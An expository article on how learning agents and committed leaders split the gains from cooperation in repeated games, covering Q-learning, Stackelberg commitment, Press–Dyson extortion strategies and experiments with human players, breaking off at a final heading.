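# Do Learning Agents Settle on Cooperation That Favours the Leader?

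## Cooperation, surplus and learning: the background

An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives payoffs, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has long examined whether agents who care only about their own payoffs can cooperate at all. How they divide the gains from cooperation is a separate question. Two agents can learn to cooperate, and continue for as long as they keep meeting, yet split the gains so unevenly that one is barely better off than it would have been alone.

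The question has some practical importance because firms that let algorithms set their prices may end up with high prices without any agreement between them. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, point out that researchers studying this danger have largely asked how likely the algorithms are to end up cooperating. A cooperation rate does not show how the firms would divide the extra profit.

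### Two games

Two small games are enough to work out most of the ideas. In each, two players, Row and Column, simultaneously choose between two actions. The tables give Row's payoff first and Column's second.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a temptation to cheat. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* illustrates it with two construction firms that bid for a city's contracts. A firm cooperates by bidding high and defects by undercutting the other.

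| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other. Each can veer away (yield) or keep going (dare).

| Chicken | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Row dares** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the other does. In the dilemma, the best response is always to defect, because defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. In chicken, the best response is to do the opposite of the other driver, because daring earns 3.5 rather than 3 against one who yields, and yielding earns 1.5 rather than 1 against one who dares.

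In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The dilemma has only one, mutual defection, which pays 1 each. Chicken has three. In two of them nobody randomises, and one player dares while the other yields. In the third, each player tosses a fair coin between the two actions, for an average of 2.25 each. The inequality in chicken is there before the agents learn anything, because the outcome that pays 3 each is not an equilibrium of a single round and both equilibria without randomising favour the player who dares.

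An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection and mutual daring both fail this test because mutual cooperation gives both agents a higher payoff. Every other outcome in the two tables passes, including the one in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing, because the test doesn't depend on how evenly the payoffs are divided.

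We measure shares from each agent's *security level*, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other agent does. In these games, we find it by taking the worst payoff from each action and choosing the higher of the two. In the dilemma, the worst payoff is 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the security level is 1. In chicken, the worst payoff is 1 from daring and 1.5 from yielding, so the security level is 1.5. Randomising between the actions does not raise either level.

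The *surplus* is what the agents together gain from cooperating, measured above their security levels. Mutual cooperation in the dilemma gives each player 2 more than its security level, for a surplus of 4 split equally. Mutual yielding in chicken gives each driver 1.5 more, for a surplus of 3. If one driver dares and the other yields, the surplus falls to 2 and the darer takes all of it, leaving the yielder with only its security level. The yielder cannot do better within the round, because daring too would lower its payoff by 0.5.

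The lone defector's payoff of 5 in the prisoner's dilemma is different because it leaves the cooperator with 0. The cooperator could guarantee itself more by defecting, so it has good reason to stop cooperating.

### Repeated play and the folk theorem

When the same agents meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other has done, which makes threats possible. The harshest threat is grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Whether the threat works depends on how patient the agents are. Game theorists express patience as a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where a payoff one round from now counts δ times as much as the same payoff today.

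Against grim trigger in the dilemma, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1−δ). Defecting earns 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through this calculation in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and repeats it for tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Sustaining cooperation with tit-for-tat requires a δ of at least 2/3, because it punishes a single defection for only one round.

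The same kind of threat can also sustain an uneven division. Suppose that both agents see a coin toss before each round of the dilemma. On heads, both cooperate. On tails, Row defects and Column still cooperates. If either agent departs from the plan, both defect forever after. Row now averages 4 and Column 1.5, so Row takes 3 of a surplus of 3.5. Column still prefers the plan to permanent defection if it is patient enough, but the patience threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because Column has so little to lose. The division can be made more uneven by having Column cooperate while Row defects in more than half the rounds. Garrido-Merchán reports that sufficiently patient agents can sustain averages of 4.3 for Row and 1.01 for Column.

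This is a case of the *folk theorem*, which says that if the agents are patient enough, every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each agent more than its security level is the result of some equilibrium of the repeated game. The general version requires a technical condition, which the dilemma meets. *Repeated Games* proves a weaker version, in which the punishment is a return to an equilibrium of the single round. It credits Fudenberg and Maskin with the stronger version, in which the punishment holds the offender to the lowest payoff the other agent can force on it. In the dilemma the two punishments are the same, since both give the offender a payoff of 1.

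So 3 against 3 is an equilibrium for patient agents, and so are 4 against 1.5 and 1.5 against 4. The theorem gives no reason to expect any one of these over the others, including the fair one, however one defines fairness. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, draw the same conclusion for large populations. Equilibrium analysis alone cannot show which of the many equilibria the agents will reach, so one also has to look at how they learn.

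### How the agents learn

**Q-learning.** A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation that it can tell apart, of the long-run payoff that will follow. It observes its own payoff and the situation it is in. After taking action a in situation s, receiving payoff r and arriving in situation s′, it updates a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

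The maximum runs over the actions a′ available next, and the learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets relative to old. Most of the time the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks at random, so it can discover when another action has become better.

The designer decides what counts as a "situation", and the choice matters a good deal. Meylahn and Schäfer let each learner see both players' moves in the previous round, which makes four situations and eight table entries. With that much memory, two learners can sustain a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, under which each player cooperates if both made the same move last time and otherwise defects. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) had already proved that Q-learning in self-play can converge to this rule, which it calls Pavlov. Meylahn and Schäfer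 kept the random moves going throughout each run and found that cooperation dominates for some payoffs and defection for others.

They also derive a formula for how patient the learners must be for cooperation to prevail. For the dilemma above, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the required δ is more than 1.5, which no agent can have, so the formula predicts defection. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4.5, with random choices in a tenth of the rounds, lowers the required δ to about 0.54. The formula is a heuristic, but it matched their simulations well.

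**No-regret learning.** A learner's regret is the total payoff it would have earned by playing the single best action in hindsight in every round, against the moves the other player actually made, minus the total it did earn. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, or below it. The learner has to observe what each of its actions would have earned, or estimate this from its own payoffs, and it uses this information to update a running score for every action. In multiplicative weights, a standard example, the probability of playing an action grows exponentially with that action's score.

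In the dilemma, every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the learner's regret, because defecting would have earned 1 or 2 more. A no-regret learner must therefore, by definition, almost entirely stop cooperating. In chicken, permanent mutual yielding also violates the no-regret condition, because a driver who had always dared would have earned 0.5 more per round. The condition does allow one driver to dare forever while the other yields, or the two to take turns daring, which earns each 2.5 on average. Its weakness is that the hindsight comparison assumes the other player would have made the same moves whatever the learner had done.

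A **policy-gradient** learner adjusts its strategy directly. The strategy is a set of numbers, such as a few probabilities or the weights of a neural network, and the learner repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that most increases its own payoff. It must observe enough play to compute or estimate that direction.

Wolfe and Plotkin describe the strategy with two probabilities, those of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and after the partner has defected. In their version of the dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up c and the partner gains b. The gap between the partner's two probabilities measures how strongly the partner reciprocates. If the gap exceeds c/b, cooperating more increases the learner's payoff, and the learner raises both its probabilities. If the gap is smaller than c/b, the learner lowers both. In a simulated population of 2,500 learners with the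 same learning rate, everyone ended up defecting unconditionally. When the rates varied, the population arrived at generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and, with the payoffs they chose, forgives about half of all defections. This happened because the slow learners kept reciprocating until it began to raise their payoffs.

In the forms described here, these are all *naive learners*, meaning each improves its own payoff while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. That assumption is correct if the opponent never changes but false if the opponent is also learning, and an agent that commits to its strategy first can exploit this mistake.

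### Equal and lopsided cooperation

The result of such learning is easy to misread, as an old experiment shows. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001), Littman and Stone paired Q-learners on the two payoff tables above. Some learners had no memory, and others remembered only their own last move. Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000, across 100 runs.

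In the dilemma, two memoryless learners earned about 1.18 each, which counts as *no cooperation*. Most of what they earned above the security level of 1 came from random moves.

In chicken, the same kind of pair earned payoffs that varied widely from run to run, even though their average of 2.45 suggests a fair amount of cooperation. The pairs tended to settle into one of the two uneven equilibria, where one learner dared and earned about 3.5 while the other yielded and earned about 1.5. Which learner dared was a matter of chance. This is *lopsided cooperation*, in which both learners do at least as well as they would without cooperating, but one takes most of the surplus (here, practically all of it).

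Learners that remembered their own last move did better in chicken. They averaged 2.87, with hardly any variation between runs, which is close to the 3 each of *equal cooperation*. However, Littman and Stone's preliminary look suggested that the learners kept drifting in and out of daring every few dozen rounds instead of settling on cooperation.

An average over both agents does not distinguish a lopsided result from an equal one of lower quality. A measure of equality, on the other hand, ignores how large the rewards are. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) scores equality as 1 minus the difference between the two agents' rewards divided by their sum. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the dilemma both score 1. The 3.5 to 1.5 split in chicken scores 0.6, which sounds moderate even though one agent gets the entire surplus. The same formula gives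 0 when applied to the gains above the security level, which are 2 and 0.

Larger trained systems can also reach a high total reward that is divided unequally. The same paper compares its own method with QMIX, an algorithm that trains agents to maximise their total reward. QMIX reached a high collective score, but with large inequalities between the two agents.

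## The most a committed leader can take

The folk theorem allows almost any division of the surplus in a repeated game. The range narrows if one agent, the *leader*, can fix its strategy first. The other agent, the *follower*, sees that strategy and chooses a best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who observed in the 1930s that one of two competing firms can profit by committing to its plans before the other does.

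The *Stackelberg value* is the highest payoff the leader can get in this way:

Stackelberg value = max over s of L(s, b(s))

Here s is the leader's strategy, b(s) is the follower's best response to it, and L is the leader's payoff. The leader may commit to a mixture, which gives each action a fixed probability. Under the usual definition, a follower with several best responses picks the one the leader prefers.

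### Commitment in a single round

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm began the study of how to compute such commitments. The game below is based on one of their examples, with Row as the leader.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players move at the same time, Row plays top, because top gives Row 1 more than bottom whatever Column does. Column's best response is left, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If Row instead commits to bottom, Column switches to right and Row gets 3. Bottom is still the worse action against either of Column's choices, but committing to it changes Column's choice.

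Row does better still by committing to a fair coin toss between top and bottom. Column then earns 0.5 on average from left and 1 from right, so Column plays right and Row averages 3.5. Column would have preferred Row to commit to bottom, but Row has already committed by the time Column moves, and playing left would lower Column's average payoff by another half a point.

Row can play top more than half the time and still have Column choose right. If Row plays top with probability p, Column earns p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so right remains a best response as long as p is at most 2/3. Row's payoff is then 3 + p, so its Stackelberg value is 3.67, reached at p = 2/3.

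| Row commits to | Row gets | Column gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (simultaneous play) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| bottom | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| top half the time | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| top two thirds of the time | 3.67 | 0.67 | 4.33 |

Row's security level is 2. Column's is 0.67, which it can guarantee by playing left two thirds of the time. Row therefore takes the whole surplus at its best commitment. The surplus is smaller than it would be if Row committed to bottom, because each shift towards top lowers Column's payoff by twice as much as it raises Row's.

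For larger games, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes a method based on linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. For each follower action, one linear program finds the mixture with the highest payoff for the leader among those that make this action a best response. The leader then picks the mixture with the highest payoff overall.

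If Row plays top with probability exactly two thirds, Column is indifferent between left and right. If Column went left, Row would get 1.67 instead of 3.67. Row can avoid the tie by playing top with probability 0.66, so that right earns Column 0.68 and left earns it 0.66. This lowers Row's payoff by less than 0.01. A leader can therefore keep nearly all of the surplus, but must leave the follower enough to make compliance strictly better than the alternative.

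Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that such ties are the rule. If one draws the leader's payoffs at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a single action or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader. Moving away from the tie, as Row did, gives the follower a strict best response but leaves the leader exposed to the follower's mistakes. If Column lapsed now, it would lose 0.02 and Row would lose 2.

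### Committing to an algorithm

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower's best response is to defect no matter what the leader commits to, so the Stackelberg value is 1, the same as without commitment.

Over many rounds, the leader can commit to an algorithm that chooses each move based on earlier moves. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, analyse this case for a known number of rounds, T, without discounting. If the leader commits to grim trigger, cooperating until the follower defects and then defecting permanently, the follower cooperates until the last round and the leader averages almost 3. If the leader instead defects for the first half of the game and cooperates for the second, with the same threat of permanent defection throughout, the follower still cooperates until the last round. The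 leader then averages almost 4 and the follower about 1.5.

A linear program shows how far the leader can take this. Let α(i, j) be the share of rounds in which the leader plays action i and the follower plays action j. Let M₁ and M₂ be their payoffs, and let V be the follower's security level. The program is:

maximise Σ M₁(i, j) · α(i, j)

subject to Σ M₂(i, j) · α(i, j) ≥ V, with the shares non-negative and adding up to 1.

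No algorithm can earn the leader more than the program's answer. Any two algorithms, however complicated, together produce an average frequency for each outcome. A best-responding follower must average at least V, because it can guarantee itself V in every round. The frequencies therefore satisfy the constraint, and the program finds the frequencies within that constraint that are best for the leader.

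In the dilemma, the leader's favourite outcome is to defect on a cooperating follower, which pays 5 and 0. The follower needs an average of at least 1, so the leader has to replace some of these rounds with others that pay the follower something. There are three candidates:

| Replacement round | Leader loses | Follower gains | Leader's cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
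| only the follower defects | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| both defect | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Mutual cooperation raises the follower's average payoff to 1 with the smallest loss to the leader, and one third of the rounds is enough. In the other two thirds, the leader defects while the follower cooperates. The leader therefore averages 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 3 = 4.33.

Relative to their security levels of 1, the leader gains 3.33 and the follower gains nothing, so the leader takes all of the realised surplus. Their payoffs total 5.33, compared with 6 if both always cooperated. The leader is 1.33 better off than under constant cooperation, and the follower is 2 worse off.

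### The threat and the order of play

The program gives only the frequencies. To achieve them, the leader announces a complete schedule of moves for both agents and commits to punishing the follower for any departure from it. After a departure, the leader spends the remaining rounds playing whatever holds the follower to its security level, which in the dilemma means always defecting.

In a game with a known last round, the order of the schedule matters. If the leader put the rounds of mutual cooperation first, the follower would collect its 3 points in each of them and then start defecting, because in every remaining round it would get 0 for complying and 1 for refusing. Collina and colleagues therefore put the follower's worst rounds first. As those rounds are played, the follower's average over the remaining rounds never falls, so it can always expect at least V per round from continuing.

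The follower could still be tempted to grab a single good payoff near the end. Their schedule therefore ends with one or more rounds of the follower's favourite outcome, which in the dilemma means that the leader cooperates and the follower defects. If the follower deviated earlier, it would gain at most one such payoff and then lose the one at the end.

Over 1,000 rounds of the dilemma, this construction gives 666 rounds in which only the leader defects, then 333 rounds of mutual cooperation, and one final round in which only the follower defects. The leader averages 4.329 points per round and the follower 1.004. A follower that refused from the start would collect 1,000 points in total, so complying earns it only 4 more.

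The follower gets more in short games. Collina and colleagues work out an 11-round schedule in which only the leader defects for six rounds, both players cooperate for three, and only the follower defects for two. The leader averages 3.55 and the follower 1.73. (They print a slightly higher figure for the leader, but it does not match the schedule.) The leader's shortfall from the program's answer shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

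Some shortfall can be unavoidable. In another of their examples, the leader earns 1 only if the follower accepts 0.5 when it could take 1. The leader has no threat left in the last round, so the follower takes the 1 and the leader gets nothing. The leader's average over T rounds therefore cannot exceed 1 − 1/T.

This example also shows that the leader's best outcome can leave the follower with more than its security level. The follower's security level is 0, but the leader's favourite outcome gives the follower 0.5, and the leader would gain nothing by reducing that payoff.

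*Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) had already given a linear program for the leader's best strategy when both agents play through automata, which are machines that move between internal states. The game there never ends, so there are always rounds left in which to carry out the threat, and no finite stretch of rounds affects the long-run average. The leader can repeat a short cycle of outcomes and needs no reward at the end. Collina and colleagues note that their own program has the same value, so a long finite game is worth almost as much to the leader as an endless one.

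The leader needs none of this in Chicken, where one round is enough. A leader that commits to daring gets 3.5, the highest payoff in the table. The follower yields without any extra payoff, even though yielding gives it exactly its security level.

### What the leader needs

*The follower must see the commitment and believe it.* *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) describes the standard model, in which the follower observes the strategy to which the leader has committed. Believing the commitment is harder, because the leader often has a reason to break it. Once Column has settled on right in the first game, Row would earn 4 instead of 3.5 by always playing top. In the dilemma, the leader gains first and is supposed to let the follower gain later, but when that time comes, the leader would earn more by defecting.

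A follower that expects this has no reason to accept 666 rounds of earning nothing. Without commitment, both agents would defect in the last round, so neither could reward cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The leader therefore needs some way to bind itself, such as handing its play to a program that it cannot later change. The problem does not arise in chicken, because daring is the best response to a driver who yields. There, the leader only has to make its commitment visible before the other driver chooses.

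Mixtures are also hard to observe. A follower sees only top or bottom in each round, so it needs many rounds to estimate the probability of each.

*The follower must best-respond.* A follower can refuse to cooperate because it resents the division or makes a small mistake. In the 1,000-round dilemma, it then loses 4 points and the leader loses 3,329. Bulinski and colleagues recommend that leaders plan for this by assuming that the follower may choose any reply close to its best one, including the one worst for the leader. In the dilemma, that would mean leaving the follower a larger share.

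The follower's best response can also be hard to work out. Collina and colleagues construct a leader whose generosity in the last round depends on whether the follower's earlier moves describe a way to colour a network with few colours so that no two neighbours match. To find the best response, the follower must find the smallest number of colours that works, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Their schedules avoid this problem because the follower can quickly check that complying is optimal.

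*The leader must know the follower's payoffs.* Otherwise, it cannot tell how little the follower will accept. Collina and colleagues give an example that amounts to a seller that can charge 1 or 0 for an item. A keen buyer values the item at 1, while a reluctant buyer values it at slightly more than 0. A seller that knew it faced the keen buyer could charge 1 every time and earn its full Stackelberg value, but against the reluctant buyer it could charge 1 only occasionally.

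If the seller knows neither value, it has to learn from the buyer's behaviour. To earn even half of its Stackelberg value from the reluctant buyer, it must sell at a price of 0 in at least half of the rounds. The keen buyer can get the same low prices by copying the reluctant one, and the seller cannot tell them apart. So no learning seller can guarantee itself much more than half of its Stackelberg value against both buyers. A follower with private payoffs can therefore keep part of the surplus.

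*Only one agent may commit.* If both try to lead, they can lose the surplus they are competing for. If both drivers in chicken commit to daring, each gets 1, which is below the security level of 1.5. If both agents in the dilemma commit to the leader's schedule, both defect in the first round. Each treats the other's defection as a departure from its schedule and carries out its threat, so they earn 1 each until the end.

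### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

An agent that cannot bind itself may still get the benefits of commitment if others think it might be bound. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the main result in 1989, and Li and Pei (2021) set it out in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*. A patient player faces an endless series of opponents, who each play one round, care only about that round and can see all the patient player's past actions. The opponents also give some probability, however small, to the player being a type that always plays the single action it would be best to commit to. If the player is patient enough, its payoff in every equilibrium is at least what this commitment would have given it, minus an arbitrarily small amount.

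The reason is that the player can imitate the committed type, and the opponents cannot doubt it indefinitely. Suppose a firm wants customers to buy its expensive product but is tempted to save on effort. Customers buy only if they think high effort is at least 50% likely, and they start out believing there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to it. When they refuse to buy, they must think high effort is less than 50% likely, whereas a committed firm would make it for certain. So each time they refuse and the firm makes the effort anyway, the probability that it is committed more than doubles, by Bayes' rule. After six such rounds the probability exceeds 64%, and customers then buy for as long as the effort continues, so a patient firm loses little overall from the six bad rounds.

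The theorem constrains the firm's payoff more tightly than its behaviour. Li and Pei show that in some equilibria even an extremely patient player departs from its commitment action in a substantial share of rounds, as long as this does not lower its average payoff.

This kind of reputation would not earn the leader 4.33 in the dilemma. An opponent that plays only once can't be punished in later rounds, so it defects. The leader's best single action to commit to is then defection, which gives it a payoff of 1. The leader's schedule works only on a follower that keeps playing and values future payoffs.

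Such a follower is also harder to convince. Atakan and Ekmekci explain in *Reputation in Repeated Moral Hazard Games* (2014) that a patient follower may accept losses now to test whether the leader will carry out its threats. Cripps and Thomas (1997) showed that such testing can make a reputation not worth building when two equally patient agents observe each other's actions perfectly.

Atakan and Ekmekci find conditions under which reputation regains its full effect. The leader must see the follower's actions only through a noisy signal, so that every reward and punishment in the leader's strategy is used from time to time and the follower learns what each one is. The follower must also give some probability to the leader being a suitable committed type. Finally, either the leader's best feasible outcome must give the follower strictly more than its security level, or a single action must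 secure that outcome for the leader. Chicken qualifies because daring secures the leader's best outcome. The dilemma does not qualify, because the leader's best outcome leaves the follower with exactly 1 and no single action achieves it. The result also fails if the leader is similarly unsure whether the follower is committed, whereas the theorem for short-lived opponents holds even with uncertainty on both sides.

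### From the theorem to learning agents

The Stackelberg value is what a leader could obtain if all these conditions held, but it is not a prediction of what two learning agents will do. According to Garrido-Merchán, game theory specifies which outcome of an interaction is rational, while reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from its rewards, specifies a procedure that might reach that outcome.

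Some learning procedures cannot produce the leader's strategy. In the dilemma, the leader has to cooperate in a third of the rounds, and a no-regret learner cannot keep doing that. Collina and colleagues prove that in one small game, built much like the first example above, no algorithm can both have vanishing regret and come close to the best commitment. The two goals are compatible in games where one agent's gain is always the other's loss, but those games have no surplus to divide.

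A learner can also get a leader's share without committing to anything. In chicken, one of Littman and Stone's two memoryless Q-learners usually did, although both started learning at the same time and used the same rule. In the dilemma, where the leader's share depends on a long schedule and a threat, the same kind of learners hardly cooperated.

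## Extortion strategies in repeated games

The committed leader in the dilemma needed a long schedule of moves and a follower that knew the whole of it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can take most of the surplus with a much simpler rule. The player remembers only the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on its outcome. With the right four probabilities, one for each possible outcome, the long-run average payoffs satisfy

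own payoff − P = χ × (other's payoff − P)

whatever the other player does. P is the payoff of mutual defection. In the dilemma used so far P is 1, which is also each player's security level, so the equation compares the two players' gains from cooperation. An *extortion strategy* is a rule that enforces this relation with an extortion factor χ (the Greek letter chi) above 1. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains 3 points for every point the other player gains.

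### Why the algebra works

The table below gives one of Press and Dyson's strategies, for χ = 3. Gains are payoffs minus 1.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain − 3 × other's gain | Adjustment | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 (0.85) |
| only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 (0.50) |
| only the other cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | +7/26 | 7/26 (0.27) |
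| both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner's next probability of cooperating is its own last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus the adjustment. The adjustment is the number in the second column divided by 26.

Over a long game, the adjustments must average zero, because a player can't keep switching from cooperation to defection without switching back about as often. Each adjustment is a fixed fraction of the difference between the extortioner's gain and three times the other player's gain, so that difference must also average zero. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the other player's, however the other player chooses its moves.

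This short proof comes from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). In their own proof, Press and Dyson write the average payoffs as ratios of determinants, which are numbers computed from a square table. Their rule makes two columns of one table identical, so that table's determinant is zero, which is why they called the family *zero-determinant strategies*. Some strategies in the family fix the other player's average payoff at a chosen value between 1 and 3, regardless of what that player does. None lets a player fix its own average payoff.

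The divisor, here 26, can be any number from 13 upwards. A larger divisor makes the extortioner repeat its last move more often, but the relation between the payoffs stays the same.

Remembering more rounds does not help a player against an extortioner who remembers only one. Press and Dyson prove that, against such an opponent, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same average payoffs as some strategy that also remembers one round. A longer memory would not give the extortioner more control either. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove that if a strategy of any complexity can enforce a relation between expected payoffs, so can a strategy that remembers one round. Discounting does weaken the extortioner, who can enforce fewer relations when later rounds count for less.

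### How much the extortioner earns

Suppose the other player cooperates in every round and the extortioner cooperates in a share x of them. The extortioner gains 4 − 2x per round and the other player gains 3x − 1. The relation holds when x = (4 + χ)/(2 + 3χ), which gives these average payoffs:

extortioner: (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ)

other player: (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ)

| χ | Extortioner cooperates in | Extortioner gets | Other gets | Extortioner's share of the surplus |
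|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of rounds | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 75% |
| 5 | 53% | 3.94 | 1.59 | 83% |
| 10 | 44% | 4.13 | 1.31 | 91% |
| very large | close to 33% | close to 4.33 | close to 1 | close to 100% |

At χ = 1 the payoffs are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this. As χ grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33 and the other player's approaches 1. A committed leader and its follower have the same limiting payoffs, produced by the same mix of outcomes. Like the leader, the extortioner has to stop just short of the limit so that the other player still has a reason to cooperate.

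The same algebra works in chicken for extortion factors up to 5. At χ = 5, the extortioner keeps daring forever after daring once. If the other driver always yields, the extortioner gets 3.5 and the other driver gets 1.5, the same payoffs a leader could get by committing to dare.

### Why a payoff-maximising opponent gives in

Once the extortioner has fixed its strategy, the other player can increase its own payoff only by increasing the extortioner's payoff χ times as much. Against the strategy in the first table, a player that cooperates at random in half of the rounds earns 1.52 and the extortioner earns 2.56. If the player always cooperates, it earns 1.91, the most it can earn against this strategy, and the extortioner earns 3.73.

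A learner that improves its strategy in small steps can learn to cooperate even if it starts by always defecting. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so the learner has to cooperate first. With χ = 3, the learner immediately loses 1 point each time it tries this. But the extortioner sometimes responds by cooperating, and by defecting in those rounds the learner gains an average of 2.15 points per attempt, for a net gain of 1.15. The net gain falls to 0.37 at χ = 10, so a defecting learner has little incentive to change when χ is high.

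Press and Dyson simulated learners that improved their strategies in small steps against an extortioner with χ = 5, varying how easily the learner could change each part of its strategy. Every learner they tried ended up cooperating fully, and the extortioner got its maximum score of 3.94. They did not prove that small improvements always lead to full cooperation.

The effect of extortion depends on the game's payoffs. In the dilemma, the two players together earn 5 when only one defects and 2 when both do. If they earned less together when only one defected than when both did, a learner that always defected would lose by starting to cooperate. Chen and Fu (2023) show in *Outlearning extortioners* that in such games an extortioner can even earn less than its opponent. They also find fixed strategies against which a higher χ lowers the extortioner's own payoff.

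The learner must also judge a strategy by its long-run payoff. A no-regret learner doesn't, so it ends up defecting against an extortioner too.

Two extortioners gain nothing when they play each other. If each keeps its own gain at three times the other's, each gain must equal nine times itself, so both must be zero. They stop cooperating the first time both defect in the same round, since neither will be the first to resume cooperating.

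An opponent that understands the situation may also refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. With χ = 3, an opponent that always defects gives up 0.91 points per round and lowers the extortioner's score by 2.73. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might respond by lowering χ. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, the opponent loses points and gains nothing in return.

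The extortioner has its own reason to change strategy, because it would earn 5 per round by always defecting against an opponent that always cooperates. Extortion therefore depends on commitment, as the leader's schedule did.

### People facing an extortioner

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs matched those in the table for the dilemma, and each point was worth 10 cents. The students did not know how many rounds there would be or what kind of opponent they faced.

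For 30 of the students, the program used extortion with χ at 3 or 1.5. For the other 30, it used one of two *generous* strategies. A generous strategy links how far each player's payoff is from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, so that if both fall short, the generous player falls short by more. Against all four strategies, a student would earn the most by always cooperating. This would give each side 30 cents a round against a generous program, but 37 cents to the program and 19 to the student against the stronger extortioner.

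The extortioners outscored the students but earned much less than this. The stronger extortioner averaged 19.2 cents a round, while its opponents averaged about 13 cents. The milder one averaged 20.8 cents, and the two generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7 cents. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7% against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

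A student who cooperated 10% less against the stronger extortioner lost 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and his co-authors interpret the withheld cooperation as punishment for unfair treatment, and more than half of the students said in a questionnaire that equality had affected their decisions. The researchers consider a lack of time to learn a less likely explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

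But the generous programs were also easier to cooperate with by accident. The students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. A player who mostly copies the program's last move quickly reaches steady cooperation with a generous program, because it always cooperates after mutual cooperation. Against an extortioner, the same habit leads back to mutual defection, and the player may never find out that cooperating more would raise their payoff.

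Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested both explanations with 256 students. They used the stronger extortioner and the stronger generous program from the earlier experiment. They varied the length of the game and whether the students knew they were playing against a fixed computer program.

| | Students knew it was a program | Students did not know |
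|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | no significant difference | generosity earned more |
| **500 rounds** | extortion earned more | generosity earned more |

In the long games against a known program, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. The students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. By the last 60 rounds, the extortioner was averaging 3.13, more than it would have scored from mutual cooperation but well below its maximum of 3.73.

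Neither time to learn nor knowing that the opponent was a program was enough by itself. Students who did not know cooperated less with the extortioner as the 500 rounds went on. This decline is hard to explain by slow learning, but it fits the idea that people resist unfair treatment when they think someone might be responsible for it. Students who knew but played only 60 rounds had little time to work out the program's probabilities.

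### People as extortioners

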